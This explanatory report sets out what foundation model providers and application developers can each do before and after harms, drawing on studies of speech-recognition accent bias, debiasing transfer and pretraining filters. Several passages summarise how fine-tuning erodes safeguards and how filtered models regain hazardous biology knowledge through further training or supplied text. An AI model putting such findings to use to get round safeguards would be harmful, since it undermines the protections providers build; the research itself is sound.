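# Preventing and Responding to Harms from Foundation Models: What Model Providers and Application Developers Can Each Do

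## What counts as proactive or reactive, and who are the parties?

A foundation model is an AI model that one organisation trains on a large and varied body of data, and that the same organisation or others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots, but others work with images, speech, or several types of data at once. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey from Stanford University. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished. Many products are built on it, and most people use it only through one of those products.

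Different organisations often make the foundation model and the product built on it, so a harm can easily go unaddressed by either. The model provider may never see the product that injured someone, and the application developer may be unable to change the model. Proactive measures are taken before anyone is hurt and reactive measures afterwards, and not every company in the chain can take them.

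### The chain from provider to affected person

Bommasani and colleagues divide the path from data to consequences into five stages. People create data, somebody selects and filters it into datasets, and an organisation trains a model on those datasets. In the fourth stage, adaptation, somebody turns the model into a system that does a particular job. In the fifth, deployment, the system starts to affect people. Adaptation can mean fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, purpose-specific dataset, or just writing a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language. Developers often add conventional software around the model too, such as rules that block certain outputs.

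Suppose a company sells software for first-round job interviews. Applicants answer questions on camera, a speech model transcribes their answers, and a scoring program rates the text. The company buys access to the speech model from a larger firm. The larger firm is the model provider, which trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it. The interview software company is the application developer because it builds a product on the model. An employer that puts its applicants through the software is the deployer. The recruiter who reads the scores is a user, and the applicant is the affected person, who chose neither the model nor the product and may not know whose model it is. In other products, the user and the affected person are the same, as when someone asks a chatbot about a rash and is harmed by a wrong answer.

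Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides the parties more finely. The non-profit coalition drew it up after a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. It covers models with open weights, whose parameters others can download, run and alter. Alongside providers and application developers, it lists model adapters, who modify a released model, and hosting services, which store models for download or run them for customers.

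These labels describe an organisation's role in a given product, and one organisation can have several roles. Google was provider, developer and deployer at once when it trained BERT, an early language model, and used it in its own search engine. OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, reached programmers through GitHub's Copilot. Partnership on AI sees a trend towards single firms running everything from the computing hardware to the finished app. It thinks this may simplify accountability but also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the firm is doing.

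The line between developer and user is also blurry. Schneider (2022) points out in *Foundation models in brief* that prompting lets users instruct a system much as developers do. An employer that pastes interview answers and its own marking scheme into a general chatbot has become an application developer, even if it doesn't see itself as one.

### Bias in the model, harm in the product

Speech models make more errors with some speakers than with others, even before anyone builds an interview tool with them. Bommasani and colleagues call a property like this an intrinsic bias. It belongs to the foundation model itself, where researchers can measure it, and it can lead to harm in products that use the model. An extrinsic harm is one that people experience from a particular application, such as losing a job because of a garbled transcript. In one of their survey's examples, Bommasani and colleagues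 warn that speakers of African American English would be at a disadvantage if employers used speech recognition to conduct job interviews.

The bias was still there five years later, when Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech models from three technical generations in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* They used recordings of Americans reading the same sentences and measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. All nine models had their highest error rate with Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. In a 500-word interview answer, that would be roughly 42 errors instead of 14. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 was the only model whose two rates (10.25% and 9.42%) were close enough that chance might explain the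 difference. But it did worse with Indian accents than a much smaller version of Whisper, so progress for one group of speakers need not carry over to another.

Everyone read from the same prompts, so differences in grammar and vocabulary cannot explain those gaps. In free conversation, such differences add to the problem. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied two regular features of the dialect in recorded interviews with 223 African American speakers: the shortening of final consonant clusters ("tes'" for "test") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Shortened clusters mainly caused errors in the word where they occurred, while omitted verbs had a greater effect on the transcript of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but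 did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives application developers little reason to expect that the next release will fix the problem. It compared 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets of English accents, and found a statistically significant narrowing of the gap between standard and minority accents in only two of the datasets. The error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points between one generation of systems and another. The systems came from eight organisations, so a jump of that size may reflect a change of supplier as much as an upgrade.

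Whether any of this harms anyone depends on the product. Schneider gives the example of a language model that under-represents African Americans, a bias that may do no harm if the model's task is to describe plants. Likewise, the speech model's errors may do no harm in a program that only measures how long each person talks in a meeting. They matter in the interview tool because somebody judges the speaker by the text. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 people short talks with accurate or faulty subtitles. Faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's average rating by about half a point on a five-point scale, and by nearly the same amount for an American accent as for an Indian one. The penalty therefore seems to come from the errors, so a speaker whose accent produces more errors will be penalized more. However, the faulty subtitles came from a service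 with an average error rate of 31%, several times the rates that Ginjala and colleagues found for the better models, and the viewers were rating talks, not choosing whom to hire.

Bias can enter at the scoring step too. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reported for the technology site GeekWire on a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers, though everyone read the same script. A tool that used such a model to score recordings would disadvantage some applicants even if every transcript were perfect. Some harm also occurs before scoring. One applicant in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of how job seekers experience AI interviewers, found it stressful to mask an accent, and even more frustrating to know that the accent could be the biggest barrier to getting the job.

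### Acting before harm and acting after it

Bommasani and colleagues sort remedies by timing. Proactive methods "change how models are developed and deployed to prophylactically reduce harm", while reactive methods "respond to harm and make changes for the future". Reactive methods include recourse, meaning what a harmed person can obtain afterwards, such as a correction, a new decision or compensation. The distinction comes from a chapter on inequity and fairness, but it applies just as well to other harms, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or a leak of personal data. From here on, this report uses both terms in that wider sense.

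The same chapter identifies a difficulty with each kind of method, and both difficulties come from the split between model and product.

Prevention by the provider depends on observation downstream. Say the speech firm adds recordings of African American English to its training data, and the error rate falls on its own tests. That is good news about the model. It does not tell the firm whether fewer applicants now lose jobs they should have got, because that also depends on how the scoring program treats transcription errors and on where the employer sets the pass mark. Somebody has to watch the tool in use to find out. (How often improvements upstream do reach the application is a matter for experiment.)

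Recourse requires complaints to travel in the opposite direction, from the applicant to the provider. The applicant complains to the employer, if to anyone. For the speech model to improve, the employer must pass the complaint to the interview company, which must work out that the error was in the transcript and not in its own scoring, and then convince the provider. The provider must also be held accountable, since otherwise it has little reason to act on the complaint. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues found no mechanism for getting such complaints to providers, and no widely adopted or legally required framework for deciding what recourse a harmed person should have. They thought the provider and developer would probably share the blame for many harms, and that dividing it would be hard.

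A measure can be proactive or reactive, and either the model provider or the application developer can take it, which makes four combinations. For each combination, the table gives an example of something the interview company or its supplier could do.

| | Model provider | Application developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm (proactive)** | Add speech in under-represented dialects to the training data before releasing the model | Test the interview tool on the dialects that applicants speak, and switch off automatic scoring where errors are too frequent |
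| **After harm (reactive)** | Repair the speech model after reports of failures, and issue a corrected version | Have a person transcribe the rejected applicant's recording again, and send the employer a corrected score |

Better training data can benefit every product built on the model, but it is probably not enough by itself. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) disputes the common intuition that providers can ensure fairness by curating datasets. It proposes separate duties for providers and deployers, and emphasizes gathering information about how people actually use a model. The application developer's test covers a single product, but it can use that product's real questions, microphones and applicants. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) offers a framework for such tests. It presents them as a complement to the provider's own safety testing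 and warns that they might otherwise shift the burden away from the companies that train the models.

After a harm, the provider's fix can quickly reach customers who use the model on the provider's own servers, but it may never reach those running open weights. Partnership on AI notes that once weights are released, the original developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build with them. The application developer can correct a job applicant's transcript and score, but only the employer, as the deployer, can reverse a rejection, so this kind of recourse needs the employer's cooperation.

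The table shows who can act, which is only part of responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines responsibility by capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). The 272 experts in the study assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and affected people the most vulnerable.

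### Measures that are hard to place

A repair made after one incident can prevent later ones. If an applicant's complaint leads the provider to fix the speech model, the fix comes too late for that applicant's interview but protects later applicants. It may also protect people unconnected to the interview tool, such as witnesses in a court that transcribes its hearings with the same model. Bommasani and colleagues count such changes as reactive. So does Partnership on AI, which groups fifteen measures under "prevent", "detect" and "respond" and places the prevention of future occurrences under "respond". A workable test is whether the measure begins only after a harm has occurred. By that test the repair is reactive, even if all of its benefits lie in the future.

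A drawback of this convention is that "reactive" covers both helping the person already hurt and protecting everyone else. A company can do a good deal to protect others without helping that person at all. For example, none of Partnership on AI's three "respond" measures (penalties for users who break the rules, policies for withdrawing models and handling incidents, and transparency reports) directly gives the injured person anything.

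A complaints form is reactive under this test, even if the interview company puts it on its website before the first customer signs up, because it helps nobody until something has gone wrong. Gradual release is harder to classify. A company opens a product to a small share of users, watches what happens, and widens access if the results are acceptable. This is preventive for most users, but it works partly by letting a few people encounter the faults first, and those people need recourse as much as anyone else.

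Compensation always comes after a harm, but the threat of a lawsuit can also change what a company does beforehand. Job seekers are suing Workday, which makes hiring software, over alleged discrimination against Black and other protected applicants. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the case tests whether AI hiring companies are answerable for such discrimination, and a class-action hearing is due in March 2027. Any damages would be reactive, but if a competitor, worried by the case, tested its own interview tool on a wider range of dialects before selling it, that precaution would be proactive. This would be true even though the law that prompted it is about compensation, and even if Workday wins.

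## What can a model provider change before release, and does it reach the applications?

Before releasing its model, the speech firm in the interview example can change the training data, the training objective, and the behaviour it teaches the model at the end. It can then test the model and decide who gets access. Application developers can do little of this, because they rarely have the original training data or the computing power to train a large model. Since 2020, researchers have been testing whether a provider's fixes reach the products built on its model, and for a while their results seemed to contradict each other. Most of their experiments use text models, so the examples from here on do too.

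### From training data to release

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The provider chooses that text and can leave things out. An application developer usually can't see the text, and couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining even if it could. Filtering can take little computation; the filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) needed less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. But a provider that discovers a problem in the data after pretraining has to pretrain again or settle for a weaker measure.

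Deciding what to leave out of the pretraining data is harder, at least for social bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. On two tests, they gave each model pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and counted how often it rated the stereotype as more probable. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, but it raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the overall score on one test by 3.70 percentage points with one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 points with another.

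A model's biases also depend partly on chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained on identical data from different random starting values. Their scores were within 4 points of each other overall, but almost 20 points apart on stereotypes about physical appearance. So a provider that drops a data source to reduce one bias may increase another, and may have trouble telling whether an improvement came from that decision or from chance.

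The provider can also change the training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise. Normally this is just the error in predicting text, but a provider can add penalties for other things. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Let *s* be the probability that the model gives to the stereotyped answer ("women") and *a* the probability it gives to the opposite answer ("men"). Averaged over many questions, their objective is:

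Loss = −λ₁U + λ₂A + λ₃(s − a)² + λ₄D

Here U is −log *s*, which grows as the stereotyped answer becomes less likely. U is subtracted in the formula, so training lowers that answer's probability. A is −log *a*, so training raises the opposite answer's probability. The squared term penalises any difference between the two probabilities, and D measures how far the model has drifted from its original answers to neutral questions. The λs set the weight of each term.

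The squared term was essential. When Arzaghi and colleagues used a standard "unlearning" method without it, two of their three models overcorrected and answered "men" almost every time. With the squared term, the difference between the two probabilities in Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 0.560 to 0.059, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

This kind of retraining needs the model's weights, a modest set of examples, and much less computing power than pretraining. If the provider releases the weights, application developers could do it too, but each would have to repeat work that the provider could have done once.

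After pretraining, providers usually train the model on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. In this stage, called post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training requires the model's weights and these examples and judgements, but not the pretraining text, so it suits a provider that finds a problem late.

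However, post-training may change less than it seems to. Yahia and colleagues compared three small models before and after post-training. The strength of stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in one model and 9.7% in another, and fell by 8.9% in the third. They also copied internal activity between the two versions of each model, in both directions, and found that it was nearly interchangeable, which suggests that the stereotypes remained in much the same form. In one model whose training they followed closely, most of the bias had appeared within the first 7% of pretraining.

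Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. That is plausible, but they didn't test any debiasing method, and their comparison of 25 datasets gives providers little guidance on what to change. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they studied internal activity in models with 1 to 1.5 billion, so post-training may do more to reduce bias in the largest commercial models.

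The provider can also test the model while it is still private, when a bad result can lead to more training or a cancelled release. Application developers can test it only once they have access. Good tests can be expensive because they may need specialists to write them. O'Brien and colleagues report that WMDP, a set of data and test questions on hazardous knowledge, cost over $200,000, according to its makers. Even an expensive test can give misleading results. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. They had to discard questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

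Finally, the provider decides how to release the model. It can start with a small group of users, or keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. Keeping the weights allows it to screen requests and answers, and to treat customers differently. For example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could let only trusted users' models consult a database of sensitive biology. Test results can inform the release decision. In 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections around its model Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction.

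Open weights let outside researchers examine a model and let small organisations build on it without depending on a supplier, so restricting access disadvantages both groups. Only the provider can decide whether to publish the weights, and it cannot reverse that decision once they are public.

### What survives fine-tuning

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether a provider's reduction of bias in a model lasts after an application developer fine-tunes the model without thinking about bias. They used RoBERTa, a language model that is tiny by current standards. In an "upstream" stage, they fine-tuned it on one dataset while applying a method against bias. They then removed the part of the model that produces the final labels and fine-tuned the rest on new data, with no measures against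 bias.

The upstream stage used two methods. One penalised the model for relying on particular words, such as "Muslim", when deciding whether a post was hate speech. The other trained a second network to predict sensitive attributes, such as the writer's dialect, from the model's internal representation of a text, and trained the model to make those predictions fail. The tasks were hate speech detection, toxicity detection, predicting occupations from short biographies, and coreference resolution (working out who a pronoun refers to).

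The table shows results when the upstream and downstream datasets differed. For hate speech, the "false-alarm gap" is the sum of the absolute differences between the false-alarm rate for sentences mentioning each group and the overall rate.

| Downstream application | Measure of bias | No upstream stage | Upstream stage without mitigation | Upstream stage with mitigation | Mitigation in the application itself |
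|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Gab) | False-alarm gap (lower is better) | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech (Stormfront) | False-alarm gap (lower is better) | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 |
| Toxic posts | Tweets in African American English left unflagged, % (higher is better) | 78.77 | 78.98 | 81.24 | 77.53 |
| Coreference | Score gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that defy them (lower is better) | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 | Not reported |

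Compared with no upstream stage, upstream mitigation reduced bias in three of the four applications, while task performance stayed about the same or improved. Jin and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence that mitigation can carry over. But for hate speech, most of the improvement came from the extra upstream training alone. On the Gab data, the gap fell from 20.01 to 14.00 with that training and no mitigation, and to 12.23 with mitigation. The difference between those two results is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

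Mitigation had a much clearer effect when the upstream and downstream data were two halves of the same Gab dataset, reducing the gap from 17.67 to 10.02. For coreference, by contrast, the upstream task was predicting occupations. That upstream stage made bias worse, and mitigation undid only part of the damage. This suggests that mitigation carries over best when the application closely resembles what the model was trained on upstream, though four applications are too few to be sure.

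A provider of a general-purpose model also has to deal with many biases at once. Jin and colleagues tried this and got inconsistent results. One combination reduced bias against both group names and dialect, but another left the Gab application no better on most measures than it would have been without the upstream stage. When they tackled three kinds of bias in one model, one version failed to produce a usable coreference system in five of six runs. They warn that developers may still need to test the finished application.

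Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, started from the same model and reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. One was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to flag toxic comments, using almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they changed the model in one of several ways:

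- They applied a debiasing algorithm, which finds a direction in the model's word representations that corresponds to bias and subtracts it.
- They added random noise to the word representations.
- They replaced the whole pretrained model with random numbers, so that the application had to learn everything from the fine-tuning data.

The debiasing algorithm weakened the model's own associations between pronouns and occupations, but after fine-tuning, the application treated people much as before. It was still 1.3 times more likely to recognise surgeons whose biographies used "he" than those whose biographies used "she".

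The version with no pretraining was less accurate than the normal model (80.4% instead of 86.3%), but the two models' patterns of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93. This version evidently learned the bias from the biographies alone, so cleaning up the pretrained model could hardly have removed it. In the toxicity task, skipping pretraining or adding noise slightly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the tendency to flag harmless comments containing the word "gay".

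Steed and colleagues used regression to estimate how much of the bias in the finished applications came from each source. In the occupation task, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the application's relative success at recognising women in that occupation. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the one the debiasing algorithm achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The gap was narrower for toxicity. A 10% rise in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning a group was associated with 6.3% more false alarms, compared with 3.7% more for a large rise in the model's own negative associations with that group.

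The fine-tuning data is still hard to fix. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed. Removing comments that mentioned particular groups didn't help much either, unless they also skipped pretraining. They suspect that the model had already learned during pretraining, from insults on the web, to treat words like "gay" as a sign of toxicity. So pretraining matters even in this experiment, which is best known as evidence that its effect is small.

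Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work at the bank Wells Fargo with BERT, another small model. They used the same two tasks and also attribute most of the variation in bias to the fine-tuning data. However, their experiment cannot fully support the claim in their title, because the only upstream changes they made were to add random noise or replace the model with random numbers. They never tested an upstream method designed to reduce bias. They did find a better way to clean the fine-tuning data. Balancing pronouns did not reduce bias in their experiment either, but deleting 75 common words that the model closely associated with "he" or "she" reduced it in every occupation.

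The three studies conflict much less than their titles suggest. Steed and colleagues say their results "tend to corroborate" those of Jin and colleagues. The upstream stage in the 2020 experiments was itself a round of fine-tuning, on labelled examples from a task that was often close to the final one, so those experiments show that one round of fine-tuning can influence the next. Steed and colleagues instead edited a general-purpose model with no particular task in mind, then fine-tuned it on a large dataset full of the bias they had tried to remove. It is consistent to believe that fine-tuning strongly influences bias and that edits made before it tend not to last.

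Both teams' results also suggest that working on the application itself is more effective. In the table's hate speech rows, mitigation in the application left far less bias than mitigation upstream. The toxicity row is an exception, so a developer can't rely on this either.

Their experiments also fit different kinds of provider. Jin and colleagues simulated roughly the position of a company that sells a hate speech model for other firms to adapt. Such a company knows what its customers will use the model for and can prepare it accordingly. The provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, so the 2022 results are more relevant to it.

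### Larger models, and developers who only write prompts

Arzaghi and colleagues applied their new objective to three more recent models, with two to eight billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model to predict someone's income level, employment or credit risk from a description of the person. Disparities between men and women shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons. The improvement was statistically significant on two of the three measures of fairness, and prediction accuracy didn't change significantly.

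The new objective cut the models' own stereotype gap by 85% to 93%, but after fine-tuning on the income and employment tasks, a standard measure of unequal error rates for men and women (equalised odds) fell by only 4% to 11%. On the small credit dataset, the same measure halved for one model and nearly doubled for another. So in these larger models, some of the effect of the provider's work lasts through fine-tuning, but most of it seems to be lost. The most consistent gains came from combining the new objective with copies of the fine-tuning examples in which the person's gender was swapped, which an application developer could add.

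Many developers adapt a model only by writing prompts, without fine-tuning it. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) noted that earlier studies of bias transfer had not covered this case and that their reassuring conclusion might not apply to it.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined this at Apple in *Bias after Prompting*, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main test used 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model must say which person the pronoun refers to, and in half the sentences the grammar leaves this open. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this once from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations and once from its answers to a prompt. Earlier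 studies had often used unrelated measures for the model and the application, which may explain some of the weak correlations they found.

In all four models, the correlation between the results before and after prompting was at least 0.94. A model that leaned towards men for an occupation before prompting almost always did so afterwards. In a separate question-answering test, correlations were also high for bias about age (at least 0.98) and socioeconomic status (0.99). They were weaker for religion (0.69), sexual orientation (0.47) and nationality (0.42).

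A high correlation means the pattern of bias stays the same, though the amount can still change. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from about 22% to 10% when the model answered a plain prompt, while the occupations kept much the same order. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried prompts designed to reduce bias. The most successful existing technique cut the average bias of Llama 3 8B from about 27% to 6%, but did much less to break up the pattern in two of the other models. Giving Llama 3 8B a hundred worked examples that contradicted its strongest stereotypes still left an average bias of 15%.

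These results change the advice a provider might have drawn from the 2022 experiment, where the application learned from hundreds of thousands of biographies and could easily pick up bias from them whatever the provider had done. A prompt holds far fewer examples (a hundred at most in the Apple tests), and prompting doesn't change the model's weights. A developer who only writes prompts therefore depends much more on the provider than one who fine-tunes on a large dataset.

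The evidence still has a gap because Sivakumar and colleagues didn't debias a model and then check whether prompted applications became fairer. They say they have shown correlation, not causation. The closest they came was comparing two models before and after the provider trained them to follow instructions. Average bias, measured without prompting, fell from 40.87% to 34.06% in one and from 30.93% to 29.46% in the other, and the pattern across occupations barely changed. This agrees with Yahia and colleagues' findings on post-training.

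If debiasing helps prompted applications, a provider may not have to repeat it for every version of a model. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that the effect of its debiasing method transferred between variants of the same model.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Filtering training data has worked better against dangerous knowledge than against bias. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford studied whether a model trained without text on a hazardous subject would still lack that knowledge after release. This matters most for models with open weights, because others can train them further, which often removes safeguards added after pretraining.

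Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models had the same design but differed in how much biology relevant to biological weapons was left in their training text. To avoid handling dangerous material, the researchers measured "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts related to the subject but harmless in themselves.

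The filter had two stages. A keyword search first picked out any document with at least two terms from a list. A small language model trained on documents labelled by experts could then check these and return the harmless ones to the training data. For their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword search had picked out, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part that used more specialised text. A milder version used both stages in the final part and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

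The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, even though filtering removed one document in twelve and a keyword search is bound to catch a lot of ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues accept that standard tests may miss some losses. They also stopped training well before their models could compete with others of the same size, so it is still uncertain how much filtering would reduce a leading model's abilities.

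The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the hazardous subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, perhaps because they could use clues in the wording. A safeguard added after pretraining, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, worked about as well as filtering before the models were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly wore away the added safeguard but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subject.

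O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as safeguards added later. The barrier isn't permanent, because someone with the skill and equipment to get that far could continue at little extra cost, although they might struggle to find enough good training material. The researchers also trained models on false information about the subject, but this didn't help and often raised the models' scores.

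Filtering pretraining data doesn't seem to work on every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, those models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents. Being offensive requires no precise knowledge, they add, and a model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

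If they are right, social bias probably belongs with toxicity. Yahia and colleagues found that a model's stereotypes tend to follow how often words appear together across its training text, and deleting a few documents can't remove a pattern like that. This would explain why filtering worked cleanly for biology while the 25 datasets gave mixed results for bias, but none of these studies tested that hypothesis directly.

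O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could answer correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding the other safeguard to a filtered model helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. Many products now let a model search the web or a company's files before it answers. Such a search can return the material that the provider filtered out, and the application developer often decides what the model can search.

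## What can an application developer prevent, and what can it undo?

Providers usually let the application developer decide what a model may search, along with many other things. The developer knows what the product is for, so it can prevent harms that the provider could not foresee. It can also accidentally undo some of the provider's work. Several research teams have found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data weakens its safeguards.

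### What the developer knows

A provider that sells access to its model sees only the requests and the answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that a model in another company's product has "no way of knowing" whether there is a user apart from the developer, or what that user sees of its answers.

In the interview example, the speech model receives a recording and returns text. An identical request could come from a company that subtitles holiday videos. The interview company knows that a program will turn the text into a score, that employers will reject people based on that score, and which dialects the applicants are likely to speak. It also knows that a recruiter loses half an hour if the tool wrongly passes an applicant, but that an applicant who is wrongly failed loses a job, and the employer probably never finds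 out.

The deployer has some of this knowledge, because the employer sets the pass mark and decides whether anyone looks at the applicants below it. An interview company with hundreds of customers therefore has the model provider's problem on a smaller scale, since it may not know how each customer uses its product.

*Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a product's developers are best placed to anticipate its particular harms. Its example is an app that uses a foundation model to retouch photos for social media. Reshaping a face or changing a skin tone has many harmless uses, but a "beauty filter" may use these edits to make people look thinner or lighter-skinned, and researchers have linked older filters of this kind to body image disorders in teenagers. The paper says the app's developers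 should consult social psychologists before release. Its evidence is about older technology, but the example shows why testing the model alone would miss the problem, because the model is correctly making the edits the app was built to request.

### From choosing a model to deciding not to build

The developer's first chance to prevent harm comes when it chooses a model. Ginjala and colleagues found that a model that does well with one group of speakers may do badly with another, so the right choice depends on who will be applying, and a general ranking is a poor guide.

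Tests on those applicants should check whether transcription errors change the decision. The interview company could collect recordings from past applicants who agree to it, have people transcribe them accurately, and score each interview twice, once from the accurate transcript and once from the model's. Transcription errors would have harmed the applicants who pass with the accurate transcript but fail with the model's. If most of them speak the same dialect, the company has found an extrinsic harm before it happened. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

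Written instructions are the easiest measure to implement. The company can tell the scoring model to judge what an applicant says and ignore grammar. How well this works varies from model to model, as it did with the debiasing prompts in the Apple experiments.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model or comes out of it. One might reject a recording with too much background noise, and another might withhold a score when the transcript looks garbled. Filters catch only the problems somebody thought to look for, and they can have their own biases, as the toxicity classifier that Steed and colleagues studied did.

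Limits on permissions can help even when nobody predicted the mistake. If the scoring model can write to a list that a recruiter reads but cannot send email, it cannot reject anyone by itself. Conventional software should enforce the limit, because a model's own caution is less dependable. OpenAI warns that some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that in October 2026 the company moved its rule on controlling side effects from the most protected level of the Model Spec to one that users can override. He regrets the change, though he cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

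Whether human review catches an error depends on what the reviewer sees. A recruiter who checks a low score by reading the faulty transcript may well repeat the error, much as viewers in the experiment by Kadoma and colleagues rated speakers lower when their subtitles were faulty. The recruiter should listen to the recording instead, and needs the time to do so and the authority to change the result.

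Finally, the developer can decide not to build the product, or to leave out part of it. This makes sense when no available model is accurate enough for the people affected. For example, the interview company could keep the recording and scheduling functions and drop the automatic score. It also makes sense when the harm comes from the product working as intended, as with the beauty filter, where better accuracy would not help.

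### What the developer cannot see

The developer doesn't have the training data or the results of the provider's private tests unless the provider publishes them. If the weights are closed, the developer also can't examine the model's internal workings. A developer investigating a strange answer may even lack part of the model's input, since OpenAI, for example, can add instructions to a conversation that the developer may not know about. Some OpenAI models also reason in hidden text before answering, and the developer may get only a summary of that text or nothing.

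Good documentation would fill some of these gaps. Davies and colleagues think providers are responsible for studying the biases their models have learned and explaining them to the companies that build on the models. They point out that many language models rely heavily on Wikipedia, where only 19% of biographies are about women. A developer building a tool to write biographies would want to know that. They recommend model cards, documents that accompany a model and report its performance separately for different groups of people. If the cards gave error rates for each dialect, the interview company could rule out unsuitable speech models before running any tests.

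Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* says providers should tell developers a model's suggested uses and limitations, how to reduce its risks, and how to build on it safely. For narrow-purpose models with open weights, however, these are "recommended" practices, which go beyond the minimum. The minimum is only that documentation for developers follow industry standards. A separate minimum requirement covers public reporting, including test methods, results and gaps in the tests. The interview company would probably find that reporting more useful than a list of suggested uses.

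Even complete documentation describes the model before anyone has adapted it. Arzaghi and colleagues found that much of an improvement in the model can fail to carry over to the application. Developers can therefore use the scores on a model card to decide what to test, but a good score can't replace their own testing.

### What OpenAI lets developers change

A provider can limit developers through its terms of use and through the model's training, and OpenAI does both. Its usage policies set out how it expects customers to use its models, but such rules work only if customers follow them or OpenAI notices violations. The Model Spec describes how the models themselves should behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it whatever the customer intends.

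The Spec ranks instructions by authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The table follows the October 2025 text. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

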